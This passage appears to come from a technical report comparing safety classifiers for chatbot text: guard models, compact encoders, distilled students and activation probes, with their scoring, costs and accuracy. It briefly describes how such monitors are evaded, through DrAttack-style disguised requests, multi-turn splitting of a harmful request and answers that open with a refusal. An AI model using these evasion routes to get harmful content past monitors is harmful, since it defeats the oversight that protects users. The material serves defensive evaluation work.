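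If the model always writes its most likely word, it is in effect using a threshold of 0.5. The operator can use the score to set a different threshold. At 0.9, the example text passes, although the model would have written "unsafe". At 0.3, a text that scores 0.4 is flagged, but the model writes "safe" and never names a category. To get one, the software has to insert "unsafe" and let the model continue.

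This score is closely related to the logistic regression described earlier. In most LLMs, each token's logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed for the current position. The difference between two weighted sums is another weighted sum. A guard model's score is therefore

p(unsafe) = sigmoid((u − s)·h)

where h is the last hidden state and u and s are the output weights for "unsafe" and "safe". This is a logistic regression with h in place of the embedding. The guard model's advantage comes from how it produces h. Its training adjusts the network itself, while an embedding model stays frozen, and by the time it computes h it has read the categories, the prompt and the answer together.

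Qwen3Guard has three verdicts: safe, controversial and unsafe. "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy applied. The operator can count these cases as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The same arithmetic works with three logits. If they are 2 for "safe", 3 for "controversial" and 2 for "unsafe", the probabilities are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The strict score is the sum of the last two, 0.79, and the loose score is the probability of "unsafe" alone, 0.21.

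It is harder to get a useful score from a guard model that reasons before it answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning first, and that reasoning usually determines the verdict, so the verdict token's probability is likely to be close to 0 or 1 even for a borderline text. The operator can run the model several times and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as a score, but this multiplies the compute required.

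### The guard models available in 2026

The table lists some of the main open guard models, whose weights anyone can download. The details for NemotronGuard, Octopus and YuFeng-XGuard come from *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models that compares many guard models.

| Guard model | Year | Parameters | Policy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 billion | 14 categories | safe or unsafe, with category codes |
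| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 8 categories for responses, 9 for prompts | safe, controversial or unsafe, with category and refusal |
| NemotronGuard | 2025 | 8 billion | accepts custom categories | verdict without explanation |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | 20 or 120 billion | written by the operator | a label under that policy, with reasoning |
| Octopus | 2026 | 14 billion | no custom categories | verdict with explanation |
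| YuFeng-XGuard | 2026 | 0.6 or 8 billion | accepts custom categories | verdict with explanation |

Llama Guard 4 also accepts images. Meta built it from Llama 4 Scout, a chatbot model whose layers each contain one block that processes every token and sixteen specialised blocks that each process only some tokens. Meta deleted the specialised blocks and trained the remaining model to classify. It runs on a single graphics processor (GPU). Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* calls it the company's latest safeguard model, so the new releases of 2026 have come from other developers.

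Two older families, PolyGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian, are still in common use. PolyGuard extends guard models to more languages, and its Qwen-based version has 7 billion parameters. Granite Guardian follows the Llama Guard design with a different base model and has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues note in a distillation paper discussed below.

Guard models differ greatly in how much data they were trained on. *TRACE* lists 13,997 training samples for the first Llama Guard and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard. Much of the newer data was labelled by machine. Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million samples, some of them labelled by people. The Qwen team labelled the rest by having several of its larger LLMs vote, which gave an F1 above 0.9 against human labels on a validation set. It then used another LLM to correct some of the labels. A guard model trained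 on such labels can therefore inherit a judge's systematic errors, just as a logistic regression can.

The Qwen team generated its unsafe outputs with base models, which have not yet had safety training. The team also wrote prompts in pairs, such as one asking how to make a bomb and one asking how to make a cake, to stop the guard model from relying on surface wording.

### Policies fixed in training and policies supplied at run time

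A guard model with a fixed policy has learned from examples labelled under that policy, and the list of categories in its input mostly cues what it learned from them. To change which content it classifies as unsafe, the operator has to retrain it on new labelled examples.

This matters because published policies contain choices that may not suit a given product. Llama Guard 4's category S6 covers any response containing specialised financial, medical or legal advice. This restriction is sensible for a shopping assistant, but a chatbot built to answer medical questions would routinely violate it. Qwen3Guard has no such category, but it has a broad one for unethical acts, which includes insults and offensive language.

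Two policies with the same categories can still differ in strictness, and Qwen3Guard's two modes show roughly how much this affects scores. ToxicChat and Aegis are both test sets of prompts, but Aegis has stricter labels. On ToxicChat, the 4-billion-parameter model's F1 is 82.8 in loose mode and 69.5 in strict mode. On Aegis, it is 76.3 in loose mode and 90.8 in strict mode. The model's weights are the same in both modes, so these differences of 13 to 15 points come only from how each mode counts controversial cases.

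The mix of training examples also affects strictness. The Qwen team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made the model more permissive on borderline texts. The team used this effect to create the "controversial" label. It trained a stricter and a more permissive model on one half of the data, had both label the other half, and marked the texts they disagreed on as controversial. It then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

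With a run-time policy, the operator writes the rules in ordinary language and sends them with every text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that work this way, each with a low, medium and high setting for how much it reasons. They are based on an internal OpenAI tool that learned labelling tasks by trial and error and was rewarded when its judgment matched that of human experts. OpenAI says it can update this tool's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns the real risks.

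This design has two main drawbacks. It takes more compute, because the model has to process the policy and write its reasoning for every text. It can also be less accurate. OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. Operators also need to test each edit to the policy, because a small change of wording can affect verdicts they did not intend to change.

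Some guard models fall between the two types, and descriptions of them conflict. Meta offered the original Llama Guard's prompt as a template for custom categories, and Yang and colleagues describe Llama Guard as working under configurable taxonomies, but *TRACE* records every Llama Guard version as not supporting custom categories. Both descriptions are understandable, because anyone can edit the list in the prompt, but a model trained mostly on one list may not follow another. An operator can test this by removing a category from the list and checking whether texts that violated only that category are now classified as safe.

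### Guard models that score every token

A guard model that generates its verdict has to read the answer first. To screen an answer while the chatbot is still writing it, the operator can send the guard model the text so far at regular intervals, but the model may then process far more text than the answer contains. If it checks a 1,024-token answer after every 32 tokens and starts from the beginning each time, it reads 16,896 tokens in total, more than 16 times the length of the answer.

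The streaming version of Qwen3Guard avoids this. It has small classifiers, called heads, attached to the network's last layer, so it doesn't need to generate text. One head scores the user's prompt. Another scores each token of the answer as it arrives, using that token's hidden state, without rereading earlier text. The software flags the answer only if two tokens in a row are classified as unsafe or controversial, which is similar to one of HaloGuard 2.0's rules.

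Training these heads requires a label for every token, while ordinary data sets have one label per answer. The Qwen team therefore looked for the point at which each unsafe answer becomes unsafe. It cut the answer off after each token and had several LLMs continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, it asked a judge whether the text up to that point was unsafe by itself. The second check is necessary because a harmless opening to a dangerous answer can also lead to many unsafe continuations. The first token to pass both checks and every token after it get the answer's original label.

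### Compact encoders

A guard model only has to classify text, so it can be built on an encoder, a kind of network that reads text but does not generate it. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model with only 0.3 billion parameters.

GLiGuard's input lists the tasks and the possible labels for each, with a special marker before every label, followed by the text. The encoder processes everything at once, so the hidden state at the marker for "unsafe" reflects that label, its alternatives and the whole text. A small two-layer network turns each marker's hidden state into a logit. If only one label can be right, such as safe or unsafe, the software renormalises the logits as in the example above. If several can apply, such as harm categories, each logit goes through its own sigmoid.

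GLiGuard handles all its tasks in one pass, including safety, refusal and 14 categories of harm, whereas a guard model that generates text would have to write out the answers one token at a time. Operators can leave out a task by removing it from the input. GLiGuard was trained on a particular set of tasks and labels, and the paper claims only that operators can combine the supported ones freely. Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, it does not take a written policy as input.

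The software then combines the answers by fixed rules. One rule that Zaratiana and colleagues describe counts a response as safe whenever the model detects a refusal. This risks marking as safe the answers that begin with a refusal and then give the dangerous procedure. They used a different rule for their main results, which combines the safety verdict with the harm categories.

The training data came from the public data set of WildGuard, an earlier guard model, and GPT-4.1 added category labels to the unsafe texts. Training adjusts both the encoder and the small network on top. Supporting a new category would therefore take labelled examples and a GPU, though far less computing power than retraining a model with 8 billion parameters.

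### Students distilled from a guard model

A guard model can also be used to train a smaller classifier. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) wanted a classifier for servers with only ordinary processors (CPUs), where guard models take seconds per request. They collected about 97,000 prompts from 24 public data sets and labeled them with Llama Guard 3. They trained several kinds of model on these labels, from simple word-based classifiers to small LLMs.

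They chose the teacher by testing several guard models on separately labelled prompts. Llama Guard 3 did best, but its average F1 across the categories was only 0.517. When the teacher answered "safe" for a training prompt from a collection of only harmful requests, they overrode it. The remaining labels had no such correction, so the student could learn the teacher's errors from them.

The students use seven categories, merged from those of a public standard so that each has enough examples. Each category has its own sigmoid and threshold (0.5 by default), and a text is classed as unsafe if its score in any category exceeds that category's threshold. The operator can be stricter about weapons and more lenient about legal advice by changing those two thresholds. However, false alarms accumulate across the categories, as they do across the pieces of a long answer.

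Changing what a category means is harder, because the operator has to get new labels and retrain. Those labels may also have to come from a different teacher model, since Llama Guard 3 can only label text according to the policy it was trained on.

One of the students, an encoder, takes about 24 milliseconds per request on a CPU. It was trained only on prompts, so it has not learned to judge a chatbot's answers. The same training method should work for answers if the teacher labels them together with their prompts, but this paper does not test that.

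### Activation probes

All the designs so far process the text a second time, whereas an activation probe reuses the chatbot's own computation. The chatbot passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a hidden state, or activation, for that token. Activations contain information about what the text means, because the chatbot uses that information to choose its next word. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a sigmoid, as logistic regression does with an embedding.

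The probe that Cunningham and colleagues trained at Anthropic scores every token, using the hidden states of all layers joined into one long list. Its training labels came from a larger classifier and applied to whole conversations. An unsafe conversation may begin with several harmless paragraphs, so ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly giving those paragraphs a low score.

The researchers solved this by weighting the loss at each token by e raised to the probe's logit there, divided by the sum of these values over the conversation. If the logit is −4 in the harmless opening and 3 in the harmful part, a token in the harmful part counts about 1,100 times as much as one in the opening, so the probe can score the opening as safe with almost no penalty. In a safe conversation, the same weighting concentrates the loss on the tokens that the probe wrongly scored as most harmful.

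They also averaged the logits over 16 tokens during training. Suppose one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it each have −3. Alone, that token would score above 0.999 and stop the answer, but the average logit is −2.3, which gives a score of 0.09. When the probe is in use, a running average smooths the logits similarly, and the software needs to store only one number.

### Why a probe costs almost nothing

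Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much computation the probe needs for a chatbot based on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They assume 46 layers with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so the probe reads 46 × 4,096 = 188,416 numbers for each token. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per number, or about 377,000 per token.

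A separate guard model passes every token through its own network, which takes about two operations per parameter. A small guard model with 4 billion parameters therefore uses about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe. Even if the chatbot's dimensions meant the probe had to read twice as many numbers, the guard model would still use more than 10,000 times as many operations. By the same rule, the chatbot itself uses about 54 billion operations per token, and the probe adds less than a thousandth of one percent to that.

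The calculation leaves out the compute needed to produce the hidden states, because the chatbot has to produce them anyway. A company that rents a chatbot from another company usually receives only the text, not the hidden states. It could run an open model over the text and attach a probe to that model, much as Alibaba's system for measuring user satisfaction does, but the full pass through the open model would use up most of the saving. Hidden states also mean different things in different models, so the operator has to train a new probe whenever it replaces the chatbot.

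### What each design requires

A guard model's size largely determines the hardware it needs. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 24 gigabytes of memory for Llama Guard 4, 1.2 gigabytes for the smallest Qwen3Guard and 0.6 gigabytes for GLiGuard. Compression can reduce the memory needed. TechInformed, citing the model card, reports that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory despite having 20 billion parameters.

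| Design | What the operator needs | Hardware | If the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on embeddings | an embedding model or service, labelled examples | a CPU, plus whatever the embedding model needs | relabel and refit |
| Distilled student | a teacher that knows the policy, many texts for it to label | a CPU | relabel and retrain, or only move thresholds if the categories stay the same |
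| Compact encoder | the model's weights | a small GPU or possibly a CPU | select other supported labels, or retrain for new ones |
| Guard model with a fixed policy | the model's weights | a GPU | retrain, or test whether it follows an edited list |
| Guard model with a run-time policy | the model's weights and a carefully written policy | a GPU, with more computing per text | edit the policy and test again |
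| Activation probe | the chatbot's hidden states, labelled examples | almost nothing beyond the chatbot's own | relabel and refit |

Refitting a logistic regression or a probe takes little computing once the labels exist, so most of the work in a policy change is relabelling. If the operator has stored the prompts and answers from the first round, a judge or a guard model with a run-time policy can relabel them under the new rules, and the operator can retrain any of the smaller designs on the new labels. The stored texts may contain too few examples of something that the old policy allowed and the new one forbids, in which case the operator has to collect more.

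## How do small classifiers and guard models compare in accuracy and cost?

In most published comparisons, small classifiers and compact encoders are nearly as accurate as guard models with billions of parameters, and they run many times faster. But most of these comparisons test the models on prompts instead of chatbot answers. Some also take their test prompts from the same collections as the small model's training data, which gives the small model an advantage over a guard model trained on other data.

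### Prompts from familiar sources

Linear classifiers were already beating guard models in some tests in 2024. Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, cut small language models off after each layer in turn and trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at that point. The middle layers usually worked best. Using the first 12 of the 24 layers of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a general-purpose model, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.95 on about 1,700 test prompts. On the same prompts, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.65 with 1 billion parameters and 0.71 with 8 billion, and GPT-4o scored 0.82. The linear classifier needed only five training examples to beat both guard models and 15 to beat GPT-4o. (F1 here is an average over the safe and unsafe classes, so a rule that flags nothing would score 0.33.)

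The test favoured the linear classifier. The unsafe half of the prompts all came from one collection of harmful questions, and the safe half all came from a collection of ordinary chats. The classifier's training may have taught it to tell the two collections apart, as in Suh and Chang's experiment, while Llama Guard and GPT-4o had no such training.

Another result from the same study suggests that this advantage was large. The study's linear classifier, trained on the final layer of Llama Guard 3 1B, reached an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.65 for the guard model's own verdict. That verdict is also a weighted sum of the model's last hidden state, so the network had already computed most of what was needed to separate the two collections. The new classifier probably did better mainly because its weights were fitted to this test.

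The researchers used scikit-learn's RidgeClassifier, which fits a linear regression to the labels and does not return probabilities, although they call it a penalised logistic regression.

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) trained seven kinds of small classifier on the same frozen 384-dimensional embeddings. Logistic regression caught 94.7% of the harmful prompts, with a precision of 93.6% and an ROC-AUC of 0.984. The best classifier, which combines many decision trees, caught 95.9%, with a precision of 95.2% and an ROC-AUC of 0.990. Replacing logistic regression with a more complex classifier therefore improved the results only slightly.

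These figures probably come from a random split of the data, so that training and test prompts had the same sources. The reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about 51% of the test prompts were harmful, which is the share in the data as a whole. The test set the researchers describe would be 56% harmful, with 2,000 harmless prompts and 2,568 harmful ones from three collections that were absent from training. Whichever test set they used, every harmless prompt came from a single collection that supplied none of the harmful ones, a weakness shared with the 2024 study.

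The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The researchers give 5.4% for logistic regression, but its precision and recall imply about 6.7%. They also state that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, but the best classifier had a precision of 95.2% at a threshold of 0.25, so some harmless prompts must have scored higher.

Ahmed and colleagues rank the systems by an efficiency score, which is recall divided by the logarithm of latency (the time one request takes). Logistic regression scores 16.79 and Llama Guard 2 scores 11.90, though they took Llama Guard 2's recall and latency from earlier work rather than running it themselves. Operators cannot use this score to choose a classifier because it does not account for false alarms, and a rule that flagged every prompt within one millisecond would score 100.

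At the default threshold, the best of the seven classifiers caught none of 60 prompts that used DrAttack, a technique that hides a harmful request inside a harmless-looking structure. The average recall obscures this failure. The researchers recommend lowering the threshold to 0.03, which they report catches all 60. But they also report that most of these prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss them. This lower threshold needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

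### Prompts from new sources

The distillation study by da Cruz Filho and colleagues is a harder test because its 5,761 harmful test prompts came from collections the researchers had kept out of training. The labels came from those collections, not from the teacher model, Llama Guard 3. The researchers added 600 harmless prompts, many chosen because they look harmful. The harmless prompts came from collections that also supplied training data, which may have helped the student models avoid false alarms.

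At the default threshold, the teacher missed 26.4% of the harmful prompts and flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. A student with 0.5 billion parameters missed slightly more (29.2%) and flagged slightly fewer (3.8%). DistilBERT, an encoder with 66 million parameters, missed 22.9% but flagged 10.3%. We can't tell from these figures whether DistilBERT is better or worse than the teacher, because a lower threshold would also make the teacher miss fewer harmful prompts and flag more harmless ones. To compare them, the operator would set both thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate and compare the miss rates.

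All three models had precision above 98%, but only because 91% of the test prompts were harmful. If 2% of prompts were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 24% for the teacher, 27% for the small LLM and 13% for DistilBERT. It would probably be somewhat higher in practice, since most harmless prompts look less suspicious than the harmless ones in this test.

The study also includes a logistic regression that used counts of words and short character sequences instead of embeddings. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the seven harm categories, was 0.529 on the main set of harmful prompts, close to the teacher's 0.556 and higher than any other student's. But it flagged 25.2% of the harmless prompts, more than five times as many as the teacher. The macro-F1 score doesn't reflect these false positives because the main set contains no harmless prompts.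 It measures how well a model identifies the category of harm, which is useful for sorting flagged texts but not for deciding whether to block a text.

### Chatbot answers

Two studies compare compact encoders with guard models on chatbot answers. Training also adjusted the encoder in both, so neither tests a logistic regression on frozen embeddings.

Zaratiana and colleagues tested their encoder GLiGuard and six guard models on four public sets of answers. The table gives F1 scores, again averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, for GLiGuard and four of the guard models.

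| Model | Parameters | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 91.0 | 84.5 | 81.1 | 74.3 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 82.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 83.3 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 | 70.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 62.9 | 52.6 | 67.6 | 83.0 | 66.5 |

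The comparison with WildGuard is the most informative because GLiGuard and WildGuard were trained on largely the same examples. GLiGuard is less than a twentieth of WildGuard's size but matched it on average. On five sets of prompts, the two were also close, at 87.7 and 88.0. ShieldGemma, the largest model in the test, did worst on both tasks. Size alone therefore explains little of the difference between these models.

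These averages combine very different results across test sets. GLiGuard's second place depends on SafeRLHF, where it leads by 14 points. On the other three sets, it averages 82.1, against 88.6 for Qwen3Guard and 88.5 for WildGuard. Its lowest score is on XSTest, which contains many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Zaratiana and colleagues found that GLiGuard's harm-category component sometimes reacts to alarming words there. An operator who worries most about false alarms should give XSTest more weight than it has in the average. The researchers work for Fastino Labs, which develops GLiGuard, so an independent test would be valuable.

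The second study is closer to real traffic because few of its answers are unsafe. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the Ettin encoder, with 150 million and 400 million parameters, on a large set of prompts and answers. Seven automatic judges, two of them Llama Guard models, labelled this set by majority vote. The researchers tested the encoders on 42,899 answers from four recent LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompts came from two benchmarks not used in training, and the researchers used several attack techniques to provoke harmful answers.

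The researchers report how many answers each classifier flagged, along with its precision and recall. The best judge flagged 5.1% of the answers, 74.3% of its flags were correct, and it caught 79.2% of the unsafe answers, so about 4.8% of all answers were unsafe (0.051 × 0.743 / 0.792). The false-alarm rates in the table are also calculated from the reported figures and are approximate.

| Classifier | Unsafe answers missed | Safe answers flagged | Precision |
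|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the AILuminate benchmark's rubric (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 20.8% | 1.4% | 74.3% |
| Ettin, 150 million parameters | 42.2% | 2.5% | 51.9% |
| Ettin, 400 million parameters | 14.6% | 9.8% | 30.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.8% | 2% | 44.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.3% | 7% | 23.6% |
| "Claude Judge" (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.6% | 21% | 19.0% |

The smaller Ettin model missed fewer unsafe answers and flagged fewer safe ones than Llama Guard 3. It also caught far more unsafe answers than Llama Guard 4 at a similar false-alarm rate. The best judge was clearly more accurate than both encoders, but not every judge was better. The one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 missed almost no unsafe answers but flagged about a fifth of the safe ones.

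The larger Ettin model's lower miss rate is more likely due to its threshold than to its size, though Jeon and colleagues attribute it to size. The larger model flagged 13.4% of all answers, against 4.8% for the smaller one, so it was bound to miss fewer unsafe ones. Its ROC-AUC is slightly lower (0.929 against 0.939), so it does not rank the answers any better. An operator could probably get a similar result from the smaller model by lowering its threshold.

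Both encoders receive only the last question and answer of a conversation. This makes unsafe answers harder to detect when an attacker splits a harmful request into several harmless-looking questions and then asks the chatbot to combine the answers. The smaller Ettin model missed 50.6% of the unsafe answers that this technique produced.

The study's biggest problem is that the origin of its reference labels is unclear. The researchers say they took the labels from the two benchmarks and did not label the answers, but the benchmarks label prompts. Of the 1,400 source prompts, 1,200 come from AILuminate, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues describe all of AILuminate's prompts as unsafe by design. If the answers had inherited those labels, most of them would count as unsafe, not 4.8%, so the labels must describe the answers in some way the paper doesn't explain. If they came from judges on the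 same panel, the test would favour those judges and the encoders trained to imitate them.

The researchers also report much higher F1 scores, up to 0.90 for the larger encoder, on a subset of the answers where the judges largely agreed. These answers are easier to classify, and selecting them this way guarantees several of the judges a precision of 100%. The results for all the answers are a better guide to live traffic, which also contains disputed cases.

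### The results side by side

In the table below, "familiar" means the smaller model's training data included text from the same sources as the test, and "new" means it did not.

| Text | Sources | Study | Share unsafe | Smaller model | Larger guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | familiar | Sawtell and colleagues | 50% | linear classifier on half of Qwen 2.5 0.5B: F1 0.95 | Llama Guard 3 8B: F1 0.71 |
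| Prompts | probably familiar | Ahmed and colleagues | about 51% | logistic regression on embeddings: 5.3% missed, 5–7% false alarms | not run |
| Prompts | new for harmful prompts, familiar for harmless ones | da Cruz Filho and colleagues | 91% | DistilBERT: 22.9% missed, 10.3% false alarms | Llama Guard 3 8B: 26.4% missed, 4.8% false alarms |
| Prompts | new in four of five test sets | Zaratiana and colleagues | not stated | GLiGuard: average F1 0.877 | Qwen3Guard 8B: average F1 0.887 |
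| Responses | new | Zaratiana and colleagues | not stated | GLiGuard: average F1 0.827 | Qwen3Guard 8B: average F1 0.841 |
| Responses | new | Jeon and colleagues | about 4.8% | Ettin 150M: 42.2% missed, about 2.5% false alarms | Llama Guard 4: 65.8% missed, about 2% false alarms |

Small models show their largest advantages over Llama Guard, which is a weak baseline. Zaratiana and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 scores 13 points below Qwen3Guard on answers, and that GLiGuard has no lead over Qwen3Guard. A small model that beats Llama Guard may therefore still be worse than the best open guard model.

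Guard models can also score higher when the test data is familiar from training. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) introduces a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its results table marks some scores of NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard with a warning about leaked evaluation data.

### Where the time goes

When a logistic regression classifies prompts from their embeddings, computing the embedding takes almost all of the time. Ahmed and colleagues measured 35.27 milliseconds for the embedding alone and 37.97 milliseconds with the logistic regression included, on a Tesla T4 GPU with one prompt at a time. The 2.7-millisecond difference is probably mostly software overhead, because logistic regression on 384 numbers takes fewer than a thousand operations. The embedding model has 33 million parameters, so it needs about 66 million operations per token.

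An operator therefore saves little time by switching to a faster classifier, unless the current one is unusually slow. A random forest, which averages 500 decision trees in this study, brought the total to 167 milliseconds. A smaller embedding model would save more time. If the operator already computes embeddings for another purpose, such as search, the safety check adds almost no computation. One embedding can also serve many classifiers, so checking ten policies takes one pass through the embedding model and ten weighted sums.

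The table shows how long the software takes per text when it processes texts one at a time. Hardware and text lengths differ between studies, so only times from the same hardware can be compared directly.

| Classifier | Hardware | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | six-core desktop CPU | 1.1 ms |
| DistilBERT | same CPU | 24.5 ms |
| 0.5-billion-parameter LLM, compressed to 8 bits | same CPU | 127.5 ms |
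| Embedding and logistic regression | T4 GPU | 38.0 ms |
| Ettin 150M | machine with eight V100 GPUs | 15.7 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | same machine | 917 ms |
| GLiGuard, 256 tokens | A100 GPU | 32 ms |
| ShieldGemma 27B, 256 tokens | A100 GPU | 138 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, 256 tokens | A100 GPU | 428 ms |

Most of these times are medians or averages, but users notice the slowest requests. An operator that promises a response within 100 milliseconds can't rely on the median. When Ahmed and colleagues timed the whole process, including overheads such as data conversion, logistic regression took a median of 41 milliseconds, but 1% of requests took around 326 milliseconds or longer.

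ShieldGemma has more than three times as many parameters as Qwen3Guard 8B but took less than a third of the time. It generates only one token, "Yes" or "No", whereas Qwen3Guard writes several lines. An operator who needs only a score could read the probabilities at Qwen3Guard's verdict token and stop there, which would remove much of the delay. The table therefore compares GLiGuard with the slowest way of using Qwen3Guard.

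The speed comparison also depends on the software used to run the guard models. Zaratiana and colleagues used the standard generation function of the Hugging Face Transformers library, but companies that serve LLMs at scale normally use faster software. In their tests, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard handled about 2.3 texts a second whether they sent texts singly or in batches of 16, while the 8-billion-parameter version handled 2.5 singly and 19 in batches. The smaller model should not be slower than the larger one in batches, so its measurement is probably faulty. GLiGuard would very likely still be faster than guard models run on better serving software, but perhaps not by the reported factor of 13 to 16.

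Compressing a model can reduce its accuracy. The 0.5-billion-parameter student in the table scored a macro-F1 of 0.503 in full precision and 0.467 after compression. Its miss rate and false-alarm rate above are from the full-precision version, but its speed was measured on the compressed version.

### What a thousand texts cost

In batches of eight, the smaller Ettin model handled 244.8 texts a second and Llama Guard 4 handled 1.31. The machine cost $22.03 an hour, so 1,000 texts cost about 2.5 cents with Ettin and $4.67 with Llama Guard 4.

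These prices do not carry over to other set-ups. Waibl and colleagues put the cost of running an 8-billion-parameter guard model in batches at 1.1 cents per 1,000 outputs. That is less than half the cost of running the smaller Ettin model, which is one-fiftieth the size. The difference must come from the hardware and software. Jeon and colleagues counted the cost of all eight GPUs for every model, although a model with 150 million parameters fits easily on one. Llama Guard 4 also gained almost nothing from batching in their test, which suggests that the serving software was not using the GPUs well.

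A compact encoder doesn't need a GPU. Jeon and colleagues mention a small CPU machine that costs $0.25 an hour, although they don't report Ettin's speed on it. In the distillation study, DistilBERT took 28 milliseconds per prompt on two processor cores. If it were equally fast on the $0.25 machine, 1,000 prompts would take 28 seconds and cost about 0.2 cents, and ten million prompts a day would cost about $19 a day. These are rough estimates for short prompts, and long chatbot answers would cost more.

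Guard models that reason before giving a verdict are the most expensive to run, and the reasoning may not improve accuracy. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compares versions of the same model with and without written reasoning, at 1.24 billion and 3 billion parameters. Reasoning changed the model's initial verdict on only about 5% of inputs and did not measurably change accuracy, but it made the model about 100 times as expensive to run. An encoder with 395 million parameters matched the smaller reasoning model overall and caught more unsafe text at a very low false-alarm rate. The comparison at a low false-alarm rate is more useful to an operator with a lot of safe traffic. These results may not apply to a much larger model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which has to interpret a policy that it did not learn during training.

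*GLiNER Guard* (2026) also recommends compact encoders for production use, as a middle tier between narrow classifiers and large guard models. (Its model is also called GLiGuard for short, but is separate from the GLiGuard of Zaratiana and colleagues.) An encoder could decide most texts and pass uncertain ones to a slower judge, as Jeon and colleagues propose. The operator would pay for the judge on only a fraction of the traffic, but the judge could not correct unsafe texts that the encoder had confidently passed.

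### The missing direct comparison

None of these studies tests both a logistic regression on frozen embeddings and a guard model on the same chatbot answers with the same human labels. Al-Kaswan and colleagues came close, but they compared their classifier with prompted general-purpose LLMs rather than guard models.

Existing results suggest that frozen embeddings contain enough information to separate most harmful prompts from harmless ones, at least when the prompts come from familiar sources. GLiGuard's results against WildGuard also suggest that a classifier can be far smaller than the usual guard model without losing much accuracy on answers. But GLiGuard's training adjusted the whole encoder, so its results do not show how much accuracy an operator loses by leaving the embedding model frozen. The loss could be larger for answers than for prompts, because the embedding has to capture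 how the answer relates to the question.

To compare the two systems on its own traffic, an operator can have people label a set of answers that neither system was trained on. It can then set each system's threshold to flag the same share of safe answers, say 1%, and compare how many unsafe answers each one misses. With 300 unsafe answers, a measured miss rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a gap as large as the 24 points between Ettin and Llama Guard 4, but detecting a gap of one or two points would require a much larger sample.

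## What limits the accuracy of a classifier trained on judge labels?

A small classifier eventually stops improving, however many judge labels the operator collects. This can happen because the judge labelled some texts wrongly, the embedding lacks information needed to determine the right label, or the policy leaves some cases open, with no single right label. Each limit has a different remedy, so the operator needs to find out which one applies.

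### The three limits

Training on a judge's wrong labels moves the classifier's weights in the wrong direction, and testing against them counts correct decisions as mistakes. An operator who uses the same judge's labels for both cannot see either effect.

The embedding limits accuracy when it turns safe and unsafe texts into nearly the same list of numbers. If 70% of the texts in one small region of the embedding space are unsafe and 30% are safe, the best possible rule flags them all and is wrong on 30%. More training examples from that region won't reduce that error. Long answers are especially prone to this problem because averaging can hide a short dangerous passage and truncation can remove it.

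Sandoval and Topcu's experiment on correcting guard models shows how much a classifier's input matters when the labels stay the same. Logistic regressions using the guard model's hidden state detected 29% to 81% of the unsafe texts the model had passed, depending on the guard model and data set. Those using only the guard model's score detected 3% to 70%, and those using counts of words and short character sequences detected 7% to 56%. The hidden state gave the best result in all six combinations of guard model and data set.

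The policy limits accuracy when careful readers who know it still disagree about how to label an answer. For example, Yang and colleagues make an exception to their rule on translating harmful text when the answer clearly presents the text as part of criticism or risk analysis, and they label cases in between "disputed". A classifier with only two labels has to choose one for these cases, and some reasonable reviewers will object to either choice. Making the policy more specific can fix this, but improving the judge or embedding can't.

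### Telling them apart

The simplest check is a learning curve. The operator trains the classifier on 1,000 labels, then 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, and measures each version's accuracy on the same held-out texts. If accuracy is still rising at 8,000, the main limit is the amount of training data. If it has flattened, something else limits accuracy, but the curve doesn't show what.

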